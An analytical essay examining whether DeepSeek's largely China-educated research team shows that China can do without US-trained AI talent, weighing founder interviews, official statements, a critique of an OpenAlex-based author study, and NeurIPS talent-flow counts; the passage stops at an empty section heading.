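# Does DeepSeek's largely domestically trained team show that China no longer needs US-trained AI talent?

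## What DeepSeek's founder and Chinese officials say about the team

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, in eastern China. Liang Wenfeng, who studied AI at Zhejiang University and never studied abroad, founded it in May 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, the hedge fund he already ran. It builds large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and publishes their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that anyone can download and run the models. The company released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and R1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers, on 20 January 2025, according to its release log (DeepSeek, 2025). Within days, the company's app had passed ChatGPT to top the free iPhone charts in both China and the United States, Zhao (2025) reported in *Behind China's rising AI startup DeepSeek* for the state broadcaster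 CGTN.

High-Flyer paid for everything at first. It trades by computer model, and by 2021 it managed about 100 billion yuan. That year it put 1 billion yuan into a computing cluster with roughly 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, when few Chinese companies had as many. The journalist Lily Yu, who got Liang's first public interview (*The Madness of High-Flyer*, 2023), noted that almost all of China's leading quantitative funds had founders who had worked at an American or European fund, and that High-Flyer was the exception. So Liang had already built one business with local beginners before he tried it in AI. Outside investors came in only in 2026. Tencent and the battery maker CATL led the second round, which TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* put at 105.5 billion yuan.

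Before R1, many people, including Chinese investors, assumed that the best Chinese AI researchers earned their doctorates in the United States and usually stayed, leaving Chinese companies to compete for those who came home. Allen, in *DeepSeek and AI Innovation*, described a "prevailing narrative" that Chinese innovation depends on researchers who studied or worked abroad and then returned to China. There was some truth to this. Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* (2025) cited studies of Chinese graduates who finished AI doctorates at US universities in the late 2010s, most of whom were still there five years later. A New York Times article, republished in Malaysia by The Star as *Brainpower or state control?* (2025), said that Chinese tech firms had often sought out people trained abroad.

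DeepSeek's staff seemed to contradict all this, because most of them were domestically trained, meaning they had studied and worked only at institutions in China. But a list of DeepSeek's employees is direct evidence only about DeepSeek, and people who argue from its example tend to treat three separate claims as one. The first is that China's own universities produced a single strong team. The second is that China as a whole can do without US training, which would also have to be true of its other laboratories, its chip designers and its professors. Some people add a third, that the United States can do without Chinese researchers, which is about American laboratories and who works in them.

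How strong the team looks depends a little on who tests its models. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and put it about eight months behind the best public American models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the same model looked only about two months behind. In September the company released V4.1 Flash, which scored 81.1 on a public ranking called LiveBench, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, estimated from such scores that the gap between the top Chinese and American models had shrunk from 15% early in the year to about 3%, as the Chinese news site Guancha reported in *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026). That figure probably understates the gap, given CAISI's results on tests that weren't public.

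DeepSeek is also no longer clearly the best Chinese laboratory. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in October its Beijing rival Moonshot passed DeepSeek's newest model on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The article also puts Moonshot's model ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is hard to reconcile with *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026), which reports that the model trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points on the same index in early December. Newer American releases may explain some of the difference. Either way, the leading Chinese companies are close behind the American ones but have not caught up.

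### Liang's account, 2023 to 2026

Liang rarely speaks in public, so a handful of remarks have had to carry a lot of weight.

In the May 2023 interview, Yu told Liang that investors were saying the right people might exist only inside OpenAI or Facebook's AI laboratory, and asked whether he would go abroad to poach them. Liang answered that hiring people who had done the job before made sense for a short-term goal. Over a longer period, he thought, basic ability, creativity and love of the work mattered more, and by that standard China had plenty of candidates. His reason was that an experienced person will say straight away how a thing should be done, whereas a beginner has to keep trying until something fits the case at hand. This is an argument about hiring, and it has very little to do with countries. Liang also said that High-Flyer did not deliberately avoid experienced people.

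DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made his widely quoted remarks about the team in a July 2024 interview, before V3 and R1 existed. The American newsletter ChinaTalk later published a translation titled *Deepseek*. DeepSeek had just released V2, which was cheap enough to start a price war among Chinese AI companies, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written that the company must have hired a group of unfathomable geniuses. Liang said there were no wizards. The staff were mostly new graduates of top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and people a few years out of university. When the interviewer mentioned the common belief that the top 50 people in the field might not be working for Chinese companies, Liang replied that nobody on the V2 team had come back from overseas. He said the top 50 might indeed not be in China, "but perhaps we can train such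 talents ourselves."

People read more into this statement than the founder said. He was describing the team behind one model, which was not the model that made DeepSeek famous. He said that team had no returnees, but he didn't say where its professors had trained. He also agreed with the interviewer's point about the very best researchers, and he qualified his hope of changing it with "perhaps".

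In the same conversation, he made a bolder argument that gets less attention. He thought China's best people were underrated because so few Chinese companies attempted hard original research that their ability went unnoticed. In his view, the country had enough capital but lacked confidence and knowledge of how to organise very able people. If he is right, the talent existed before DeepSeek and employers were wasting it, which would be real support for the view that China can manage with people it trains itself. But one company's success is also consistent with a rich hedge fund having hired the small number of people who were good enough.

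Two years later Liang sounded more relaxed about talent, if the leaked minutes of a four-hour meeting with his investors are genuine. The minutes appeared on the Chinese internet in late July 2026. Momentum Works, a Singapore consultancy, translated a selection and warned that the speaker had not confirmed them. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes Liang as so angry about the leak that he reportedly paused a new funding round, which suggests that at least the meeting was real.

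In these minutes Liang calls the shortage of AI talent "only a phase". He says new industries are always short of people, as happened with websites, server engineers and airline pilots, but large numbers then train and the shortage goes away in two or three years. In AI, he says, it has already eased a good deal. He was responding to an investor who had asked whether DeepSeek's partners could find enough skilled people to use its models and build on them. His answer was about a whole workforce, and it would be a mistake to apply it to the old question about the top 50. He also had every reason to reassure his audience, and pilots are a poor guide to how a country comes by its few dozen best researchers.

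Liang did name data and chips as constraints. He says the gap with American companies is mainly in high-quality labelled data, meaning examples that skilled people have written or checked for a model to learn from. Labelling costs as much in China as in the United States, the Americans started earlier, and half of DeepSeek's core researchers now work on it. He expects Chinese companies to handle the problem fairly well within a year. In 2024 he said that bans on shipments of advanced chips were the problem and that money never had been. By 2026, according to ChinaTalk's summary of the minutes, he expected China to break the American hold on hardware eventually. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, and Liang said the company could also "acquire some noncompliant chips". Investors asked more questions about training on Chinese chips than about anything else.

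In none of the three conversations does Liang describe a lack of US-trained people as something that holds DeepSeek back.

### How the hiring works

DeepSeek's hiring method follows from the theory that Liang gave in 2023. Xinmin Weekly (2025), a Shanghai magazine, described an unwritten rule that DeepSeek rejects applicants with more than eight years' experience and accepts those with more than five only if they are exceptional. This is stricter than Liang's statement that he didn't avoid experienced people, and the magazine may have presented a habit as a rule. The company also did not poach engineers from large firms or foreign tech companies.

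Employees have no fixed roles. They bring their own ideas and find colleagues who share the interest, and in 2024 Liang said that anyone could use the training cluster at any time without approval. Management assigns people and computing power to an idea only after it shows promise. The best-known product of this system is multi-head latent attention, a redesign of the part of a language model that keeps track of earlier text. It cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of what the common design needs. A young researcher had studied how such mechanisms evolved and decided to try an alternative. The company then built a team around him, which spent months getting it to work. According to the 2026 minutes, assigned tasks should still take up no more than half of anyone's working time.

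A rule against long experience favors domestic graduates, because returnees with careers at American laboratories have often used up several of the permitted years already. A company in Hangzhou that hires people straight out of university will therefore end up with mostly domestic staff, whether or not it cares where they studied. DeepSeek shows that such people can do first-rate work, but not that they did it better than returnees would have, since Liang never hired a team of returnees to compare.

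The method is also expensive. Few Chinese employers could have given new graduates unrestricted access to 10,000 advanced chips in 2023. The lesson also may not apply beyond language models. In a note to the 2024 translation, ChinaTalk's editor argued that a sharp twenty-something can advance this kind of research without a doctorate or years in industry, but that chip manufacturing is fundamentally different. If that's right, DeepSeek's success with young local staff is weak evidence about chip manufacturing, the industry Liang complains about most.

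### What officials and state media made of it

Later press reports broadened Liang's statement about the V2 team. By February 2025, the New York Times had reported him as saying that DeepSeek's core team had studied entirely in China, and Xinmin Weekly wrote that almost the whole staff had both studied and gained their experience there. The researchers' publication records are more mixed. In 2026, the Hoover Institution counted 356 researchers named on DeepSeek papers and found that over half had never held an affiliation outside China.

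*DeepSeek demonstrates strengthen of China's homegrown innovation* (2025), an opinion column published on 9 February 2025 in the state-run tabloid Global Times, made the strongest claim. The columnist wrote that nearly all of DeepSeek's engineers and researchers had studied at Chinese universities and that their average age was about 28, and concluded that cutting-edge innovation "no longer relies on expatriate expertise or foreign-educated professionals." The column's only support for this general conclusion was DeepSeek, a company of fewer than 140 people. The columnist also conceded that Silicon Valley still led in capital, infrastructure and appetite for risk. Later that month Yao (2025), an academic at Fudan University, told the overseas edition of the People's Daily in *How China Propels Global AI Innovation* that DeepSeek had achieved high performance with limited computing power through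 "localized talent teams" and open-source strategies. Yao was explaining how DeepSeek had done this, and did not make the columnist's broader claim.

Government officials were more careful than the press. On 4 March Lou Qinjian, spokesman for the annual session of the national legislature, praised the age of the people working at companies like DeepSeek. He said these companies relied mostly on "young and middle-aged talents" who were becoming the backbone of Chinese science, according to *DeepSeek's success proves China's innovative, open, sharing approach* (Fan, 2025).

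Education minister Huai Jinpeng, the official whose remarks bear most directly on the question, spoke the next day. According to *Ministers Promise Boost for Sci-tech Talent Cultivation & Financing* (Lu, 2025), he said that the worldwide attention to DeepSeek and Chinese humanoid robots illustrated the effect of innovation and "talent cultivation" in China. CGTN's *Chinese education minister highlights tech progress, sees opportunities for reform* (2025) reports that he called DeepSeek and the robots achievements in those two areas. Xinhua's *Tech revolution led by AI brings major opportunities* (2025), which the government published on its website, mentions DeepSeek only in the reporter's question.

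Education Minister Huai reasonably took credit for educating good people, but he did not say that China could do without foreign training. He spent most of his answer on planned changes: better core courses, teachers and textbooks in mathematics and computer science, more places in new disciplines, and closer ties between universities and industry. Education ministers routinely announce reforms, so this is only weak evidence that he thought the system still needed work. But the claim that China no longer needs foreign-educated people comes from a newspaper columnist, and Huai's remarks don't support it.

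### What the government does

Spending and visa rules are a better guide to official belief than newspaper columns. For years, the Chinese government has paid scientists and engineers abroad to move to China, lately through the Qiming Plan, a successor to the Thousand Talents Plan. In October 2025, nine months after DeepSeek released R1, it introduced the K visa for young foreigners with a background in science and technology, who can apply without an invitation from a Chinese employer.

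A government probably wouldn't recruit foreign-trained researchers if it believed it didn't need them. The recruitment programmes are therefore strong evidence against the Global Times columnist's picture of a China that has moved on from foreign expertise. They are much weaker evidence against the more modest claim that China would still produce strong AI if the flow of talent from the United States stopped, because any country with ambitions in AI would take more good researchers if it could get them, even if it could manage without them.

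Travel limits are harder to interpret. Insiders cited by The Decoder say a few prominent DeepSeek employees have had to surrender their passports and can no longer travel abroad freely. If the reports are accurate, someone in authority thinks these people would be hard to replace, or knows that they carry secrets, or both. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the talent shortage is temporary. The restrictions don't show whether these employees' successors will need to train abroad, although it would be odd to hold researchers' passports if you thought they needed contact with foreign laboratories to stay good.

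Employers and universities also reported shortages. At a jobs fair in Shenzhen in February 2025, robotics companies had more applicants than before, but a recruiter cited in The Star's *China faces talent shortage amid DeepSeek-fuelled AI jobs surge* (2025) said that cutting-edge research jobs typically needed a doctorate. In March, Zhu Songchun, a national political adviser who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, complained to reporters that universities had rushed to set up AI institutes and then struggled to find deans and enough qualified teachers (China Daily, 2025). These university posts require the long experience that DeepSeek's hiring rule screens out, and the next generation of domestically trained researchers will depend on the people who fill them.

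## What studies of DeepSeek's authors measured

Liang, DeepSeek's founder, was describing his own staff when he said the V2 team was all local. DeepSeek has no public staff list, but its papers name the people who worked on each model, in some cases including those who labelled the data, so anyone can look them up. Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up more than 200 of them for *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*. Amy Zegart is a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, and Emerson Johnston was a master's student in international policy at Stanford. Checking that many people by hand would have been difficult, so they used a shortcut, which caused most of the study's problems.

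### From author lists to careers

Zegart and Johnston began with five papers, which covered DeepSeek's first language model and its later models V2, Coder-V2 (for programming), V3 and R1. The papers had 223 authors in total. The researchers searched for each name in OpenAlex, a free database of research papers, and found profiles for 211 people. Each profile lists the papers that OpenAlex attributes to one person and the person's affiliation (the institution named beside the author) on each paper. The researchers used a script to sort these affiliations by date and trace each person's career. Someone listed in Nanjing in 2019, New York in 2021 and Nanjing again in 2023 would count as having gone to the United States and come back.

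Ten of the profiles listed no institution, which left 201. Of these, 111 people (55%) had only Chinese affiliations. Another 49 (24%) had a US affiliation at some point, 31 of them for one year, nine for two to four years and nine for five or more. By latest affiliation, 171 of the 201 were in China and 15 were in the United States.

The study's "Key Team" is the 31 people whose names appear on all five papers. OpenAlex had affiliations for 28 of them. Half of those 28 had been abroad, including eight who had been to the United States. On these figures, the Key Team was slightly more international than the other authors.

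The Hoover Institution's count of 356 authors comes from a June 2026 update by the same two researchers, which added the papers on V3.2 and V4. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had only Chinese ones, and 80 (30%) had a US tie.

The two years aren't fully comparable. The update used a stricter rule for whom to include and reportedly dropped annotation and business staff, who had made up 47 of V3's 197 authors. Such staff seldom have long academic records, so excluding them could by itself raise the share of authors with American ties. OpenAlex also lacked affiliations for more authors, 85 of 356 in 2026 compared with 22 of 223 in 2025. The domestic share of the whole 2026 pool would be 41% if none of those 85 had spent their careers in China and 65% if all of them had.

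### People who share a name

The 49 researchers with a US affiliation include Liang, whom Zegart and Johnston put in a group of six who had moved back and forth between China and the United States. But Liang never studied abroad, and his business career has been in Hangzhou. OpenAlex has most likely credited him with papers by other people named Wenfeng Liang.

Chinese authors are easy to confuse by name. About 100 surnames cover some 87% of the population, and international databases store names in Latin letters, so given names written with different characters can become identical. When She, Yang and colleagues (2026) converted the author names on 65,241 Chinese physics papers into Latin letters in *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I*, the number of different names fell from 81,177 to 68,601.

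OpenAlex compares co-authors, affiliations, topics and citation habits to tell namesakes apart, and uses a personal identifier, ORCID, where an author has one. Its guide to the process, *Disambiguation*, lists the merging of different people into one profile as a known failure. In October 2024 OpenAlex's chief executive, Priem (2024), told users in *recent bugs in name disambiguation* that a recent change had introduced errors that were rare but spread from one author to the next. He expected a fix in January 2025, and Zegart and Johnston collected their data that February.

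It is less clear how common such mistakes are. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, tested OpenAlex on 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe. In information science and electronics, it found over 90% of a scholar's papers. It did worse on precision, the share of papers in a profile that really belong to that scholar, which Zhao and Chen called "not high". So a profile in this field is more likely to contain somebody else's work than to lack much of the author's own. The problem isn't limited to Chinese names. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, looked up their own profiles and found eight institutions in one and 11 in the other where they had never worked.

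Allen's essay on where the team studied can be used to check some of the careers that Zegart and Johnston read from OpenAlex. He searched for the personal pages and online profiles of 31 people (not the same 31 as the Key Team, although the lists overlap) and found where 22 of them had studied. The first version of the essay, College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?*, lists the results by name, and several don't fit the OpenAlex careers.

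| Researcher | Career according to Zegart and Johnston | Education according to Allen |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | Repeated moves between China and the US | Both degrees at Zhejiang University |
| Zhenda Xie | Eight years at UCLA and Optica, an American optics society | University of Science and Technology of China; doctorate at Tsinghua |
| Daya Guo | China, UK, China, US, UK, China | Bachelor's degree and doctorate at Sun Yat-sen University, the latter jointly with Microsoft Research Asia |
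| Ruoyu Zhang | Started in the US, then moved to China | Bachelor's and master's degrees at Peking University |
| Peiyi Wang | Went to the US and stayed, at Boston College | Tianjin University; doctorate at Peking University |

A research visit could explain the US entry in one or two of these career records. It can't explain the eight years listed for Xie, which look like they belong to a physicist with the same name. Wang supposedly settled in Boston while working on R1 as a core contributor.

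The study's list of American institutions also looks odd. It includes Boston Children's Hospital, FuelCell Energy, Pfizer, a cancer center in Texas and Zero to Three, a charity for infants and toddlers. It also includes Creative Commons, which writes copyright licences, and ORCID, which issues identifiers for researchers. Both names appear in the small print of many papers, which is probably where OpenAlex found them. Borrego and Urbano found a similar error in one record, where OpenAlex had listed names from the funding section as the author's employers.

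Other entries may be Chinese institutions mistaken for American ones with similar names. *The prevalence and impact of university affiliation discrepancies*, a 2021 comparison of four databases, found that Microsoft Academic, which supplied much of OpenAlex's early data, had assigned papers from colleges of information technology in other countries to a College of Information Technology in Pakistan. The DeepSeek list includes a Center for Information Technology in Maryland, a Graduate School USA in Washington, and Capital University in Ohio, whose name is close to those of Capital Normal University and Capital Medical University in Beijing. Daya Guo's listing at Microsoft Research in Britain may likewise reflect his work with its Beijing laboratory. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* reports precision above 98% for most academic institutions but lower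 precision for companies and small institutes with short, common names. It recommends that analysts confirm every match against the original paper.

The tables don't show which entries are wrong, and some of the American ties are surely real. But merging a stranger's papers into a researcher's profile can add a foreign affiliation to a purely Chinese career but can't remove a real one, so this error makes DeepSeek's staff look less domestically trained than they are. If a third of the 90 people with any foreign affiliation got it from a namesake, the share with purely Chinese careers would rise from 55% to 70%.

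Merging different people's records into one profile also creates a link between American experience and academic success. Suppose one Chinese scientist in ten has a US affiliation on record. A profile that mixes up five of them has a 41% chance of including at least one US affiliation, and it also combines all five people's citations. The Hoover Institution's update describes the 80 researchers with US ties as the most accomplished in the pool, with an average of 4,108 citations. Some of them may well be outstanding, but bad matching would produce the same pattern even if none were.

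The Key Team figures are another hint that the records are unstable. Anyone on all seven papers must also have been on the first five, so the 31 people in the update should be the same 31 as before. In 2025, 14 of them had purely Chinese records, but in 2026 only ten did. It seems likelier that four people's profiles changed than that four people took posts abroad within a year while still writing papers for DeepSeek.

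### Why the study can't give a return rate

The study's best-known conclusion about the United States is that American universities train Chinese researchers who then leave. The study could not support this conclusion even if its records were perfect. In their summary of the findings, Johnston and Zegart write that nearly 70% of DeepSeek's US-affiliated researchers now work in China, and they call American training a launchpad, not a destination.

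The sample included only people who had written papers for DeepSeek, so it can't show what share of US-trained Chinese researchers return to China. It would leave out a Chinese student who earned a doctorate at Stanford and then went to work for Google. If 1,000 Chinese researchers trained in the United States and only 50 returned, all to join DeepSeek, the return rate would be 5%, but a study of DeepSeek's authors would find that all the US-trained researchers in its sample had returned. Measuring the return rate requires starting with researchers in the United States and tracking where they go, as the Carnegie Endowment did with conference authors.

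The 70% figure is oddly low, since nearly everyone who writes a Chinese company's papers should be in China. Some of the exceptions had probably left the company. Ruiqi Ge, whom Zegart and Johnston list as having stayed in the United States, had left DeepSeek by the time the R1 paper came out. Others, like Peiyi Wang, probably appear as exceptions because of matching errors.

The single-year stays are doubtful for the same reason. Zegart and Johnston treat a year as long enough to get to know American research but not to settle there. But in affiliation data, one wrongly assigned paper looks the same as a year in America, so the 31 people with one-year stays are the members of the American group most likely to be misclassified.

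In the update, how long researchers had spent in the United States did not predict whether they stayed there. Only 13 people had been there for five years or more, too few to rule out even a fairly strong effect. The sample also still leaves out everyone who stayed in the United States and never worked for DeepSeek.

The author lists are better evidence of whether people leave DeepSeek itself, because the company puts an asterisk beside contributors who have left. The R1 paper had six asterisks in January 2025. The version in the journal *Nature* had ten that September, and a revision in January 2026 had five. These counts are rough, because an asterisk can disappear when someone returns or when the company changes its list. Still, ten is a small share of the roughly 200 people listed.

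The Key Team's stability is weaker evidence of loyalty than it seems, because DeepSeek keeps crediting people after they leave. Fuli Luo, one of the team's 31 members, had already left when the R1 paper came out.

### What the degrees show

Affiliations can also miss time abroad. A one-year master's degree in the United States doesn't show up in OpenAlex if the student published nothing there. Time in the United States can also be missed if the database splits one person's work between two profiles and the American papers end up in the one a study doesn't use. These errors make the team look more domestically trained than it is, while mergers have the opposite effect. *The many faces of mobility* (2018) reports a test of this kind of tracking against careers that researchers had entered themselves. The publication records identified a majority, but not all, of the people who had moved.

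Allen's search is a better guide because he looked for degrees directly. He found the educational backgrounds of 12 of R1's 18 core contributors. All 12 had studied in China, if a doctorate from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology counts. Of the 22 people he traced in total, only two had foreign degrees. Xingchao Liu earned a doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin, and Zizheng Pan earned one at Monash University in Australia. Both worked on DeepSeek-VL2, a model that handles images as well as text. Another researcher had been a visiting student at Stanford, which Allen didn't count.

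In Allen's group, 9% had a foreign degree, while 45% of Zegart and Johnston's had some foreign affiliation. The samples differ, and people can work or visit abroad without taking a degree there, but the size of the gap and the cases in the table suggest that mergers distort the Hoover figures more than missing degrees do. The true share of domestically trained researchers at DeepSeek is probably well above 55%.

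Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes DeepSeek's January 2025 model as the work of "a team entirely educated in China", but nobody has shown this for the whole team. Allen found no information on the education of six of the 18 core contributors, and he didn't try to trace most of the other 180 or so people on the R1 paper. The six gaps may not matter, since a researcher with an American doctorate would probably have an English-language profile. Even so, the Brookings claim extends a result about 12 people to the whole team.

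The two approaches also differ on which Chinese institutions mattered most. Zegart and Johnston describe the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state network of research institutes, as the center of the system, with links to 53 of the authors. Peking University comes second with 21. In Allen's list, Peking University leads with nine graduate degrees to Tsinghua's four, and nobody has a degree from the academy itself. I would trust the degrees, because the academy is so large that if an author were confused with someone of the same name, there is a good chance that person would have worked there.

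Allen also looked at who had taught these researchers. He expected to find professors with American doctorates, but of the 13 advisers he could identify, eight had taken all their degrees in China and three had American ones. However, four of the 13 had worked for Microsoft Research, most of them at its Asian laboratory in Beijing, and Daya Guo's doctorate was a joint programme with that laboratory. Part of the team's training therefore took place inside an American company, without anyone having to leave China. Counts of degrees and moves between countries miss this training, which matters little to the claim that China trained one strong team at home but more to the claim that it could manage without the United States.

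### Were they inexperienced?

Zegart and Johnston used citation counts to dispute another popular belief, that DeepSeek had succeeded with untested young people. The 211 DeepSeek authors they studied had a median of 249 citations, and the Key Team had a median of 501. For comparison, the 265 people listed on the safety report for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, had a median of 338. Zegart and Johnston concluded that many of DeepSeek's central contributors had stronger academic records than their American rivals.

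The comparison is lopsided because it sets DeepSeek's core group against everyone on OpenAI's list. Across the full lists, DeepSeek's median citation count was lower than OpenAI's, at 249 to 338. OpenAI's average was about four times as high as DeepSeek's, at 4,403 citations to 1,059, because of a few very famous people. DeepSeek's median h-index was slightly higher, at 7 to OpenAI's 6. A person's h-index is the largest number h for which they have h papers with at least h citations each.

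Mergers inflate these numbers as well. The average DeepSeek author supposedly had 61 publications and the median author 24, which is a lot for a staff with an average age of about 28. Some of the citations are to DeepSeek's own papers, so they partly measure the success they are supposed to explain. By 2026 the median citation count for the whole pool had risen to 681, and the Hoover Institution itself attributes part of the rise to the attention DeepSeek's 2025 work received. The update also gives the Key Team's earlier median as roughly 700, where the original paper has 501, so small differences between groups are weak evidence.

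The two accounts are compatible because DeepSeek hired people who were new to the industry but had already shown that they could do research. When Liang described his staff as new graduates and doctoral students, he meant that they had little work experience. Doctoral students in AI can publish a good deal before their first job, and Allen found that many of the people he looked up had done serious research in graduate school.

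## Where Chinese AI researchers train and work

DeepSeek credited about 200 people on the R1 paper, and a country of 1.4 billion could probably find 200 good researchers even if most of its universities were mediocre. Whether China as a whole could do without American training depends on how many good researchers its universities train and how many move to the United States and stay.

### How many people China trains

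In 2020 Chinese universities awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering, and American universities awarded about 500,000. These figures appear in 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post article by Damien Ma of Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. China has more than four times as many people, so it awarded fewer of these degrees per person. The lower rate hardly matters to a laboratory that needs a few hundred exceptional graduates, because it can choose from all 1.7 million.

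AI teaching has grown especially fast. China added more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programmes between 2018 and 2024, over 300 of them at its most elite universities, according to *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*, WRAL TechWire's reprint of a New York Times article. Zhu Songchun complained that new AI institutes couldn't find enough qualified teachers, so some of these programmes are presumably weak.

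Doctorates are closer to what a research laboratory needs. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas* lists 596 people who finished doctorates in China in 2025, up from fewer than a hundred a year in the early cohorts. It includes only people who had a paper at one of three leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, so the total number of new AI doctorates must be much higher. But the sample probably exaggerates the growth, because it misses earlier graduates who stopped publishing before 2020. Of the people in the sample with Chinese doctorates, 79% now work in China.

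The data firm Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, 凤凰网 reports. Students make up 47% of the researchers in China, compared with about 30% in the West, according to The Economist. Excluding students, China has about 2.8 times as many researchers as the United States, down from about 3.6 times.

### Counting authors at NeurIPS

Head counts include many people who will never work on a leading model. The best-known attempt to count only top researchers is the Global AI Talent Tracker, launched in 2020 by MacroPolo, a think tank inside the Paulson Institute in Chicago. MacroPolo's staff sampled authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading annual AI conference that accepts between a fifth and a quarter of submissions, and looked up where each author earned a first degree, went to graduate school and found work.

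These studies use the country of a researcher's first degree as a proxy for their country of origin. A "Chinese-origin" researcher is therefore anyone with an undergraduate degree from a university in China, whatever their nationality, while someone who left Shanghai at 18 to study at Berkeley counts as American.

The Chinese-origin share of authors rose from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). Over the same period, the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%, while the share working in China rose from 11% to 28%, according to Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). But in MacroPolo's narrower sample of roughly the top 2% of researchers, the United States was still by far the most common place to work. Liang was referring to researchers at this level when he conceded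 that the top 50 might not be in China.

After DeepSeek became famous, people used the tracker to argue opposite things. A November 2025 New York Times article, reprinted as The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), cited the first edition's estimate that nearly a third of the world's top AI researchers were Chinese and that most of them worked for American institutions. The next month, Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* made the same case with the 2022 data, which showed that 38% of top researchers at US organisations had graduated from Chinese universities. In July 2026, a chart of the 47% figure spread on the Chinese internet as proof that China had overtaken the United States in AI. The commentator Xi Chunying objected in 虎嗅网's *全球AI人才数据图引发热议* (2026) that the chart shows where people took their first degrees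 and that many of them work elsewhere.

Xi was right, and the American reading is also flawed, because MacroPolo's newest data come from a December 2022 conference, before DeepSeek existed. They don't cover the period when Chinese laboratories caught up.

### The 2025 conference

MacroPolo closed in 2025, but others have since repeated its count. In March 2026 The Economist published an analysis of 600 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS 2025, which together had almost 4,000 authors. It found that 51% of the authors had started out in China and 12% in the United States. Of those who started out in China, 68% were working there, up from about a third in 2019.

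Multiplying the two percentages for each year separates the people who stayed from the people who left.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-origin share of all authors | 29% | 47% | 51% |
| Share of these working in China | about a third | 58% | 68% |
| Chinese-origin authors in China, as a share of all authors | about 10% | 27% | 35% |
| Chinese-origin authors abroad, as a share of all authors | about 19% | 20% | 16% |
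| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |

Between 2019 and 2025, the share of authors who had left China barely changed, the share who worked there more than tripled, and the conference quadrupled in size. If the number of authors per paper stayed the same, more than three times as many Chinese-origin authors were working abroad in 2025 as in 2019, and roughly 14 times as many were working in China. So China gained mostly by adding researchers at home, and the supply of Chinese researchers in the United States also grew.

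A larger count gives similar results. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), Ma, who used to run MacroPolo, and Binyi Yang put the Chinese-origin share at 57% and found that 69% of that group worked in China. Of all the authors they traced, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 37% and 32% in The Economist's count. The size of the American decline is less certain, because Ma and Yang put the US share in 2022 at 46%, while MacroPolo put it at 42%.

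Ma and Yang took the career histories from OpenReview, the platform that handles the conference's submissions, where researchers enter their own histories (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). Their data should therefore be much less likely to mix up people who share a name than the records behind the Hoover study of DeepSeek. But they could trace only about 40% of the authors, and people who fill in a complete profile may differ from people who don't.

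Ma and Yang report in the Carnegie figures that in 2025 the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers and China a net loss of 1,729. These appear to be totals over whole careers, calculated as the number of people in the sample who work in a country minus the number who took a first degree there. They don't mean that 1,729 people left China that year.

The sample has 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a New York Times reprint, treats this ratio as a sign that China is weak at attracting foreigners. That reading has some merit, but the ratio also reflects the makeup of the sample, which has more than four times as many Chinese-origin researchers as American-origin ones. If both groups had been equally likely to move to the other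 country, the ratio would still have been about 4 to 1.

Counting NeurIPS authors may also overstate China's strength. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and that Chinese companies, which tend to release their models openly, may be more willing to publish. Many of the best American researchers work at companies that now keep their methods secret, so the count that gives China a lead of 41% to 34% misses many of the people who build the most advanced models.

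### How many of them trained abroad

The 68% counted as having stayed in China includes returnees, such as a researcher who took a first degree in Beijing and a doctorate at Stanford and then went home. It therefore overstates how many people China trained by itself.

The Economist's other figures allow a rough correction. About three-fifths of the Chinese-origin authors continued their studies in China, so at most two-fifths had a graduate degree from abroad. Of that group, 28% had returned to China. Returnees were therefore at most about 11% of all Chinese-origin authors, or one in six of those working in China. The rest of those working in China seem to have done all their degrees there.

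This is much better evidence than DeepSeek for the view that China can manage without US training. It covers thousands of people at hundreds of institutions, and they weren't chosen on the basis of one company's success. It also makes DeepSeek look fairly ordinary, since most top researchers in China now have the largely domestic education that seemed so surprising in Liang's team.

Still, as with DeepSeek's staff, degrees don't show who taught these researchers. The one in six who are returnees could also matter a lot if they lead their research groups.

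### Researchers already in the United States

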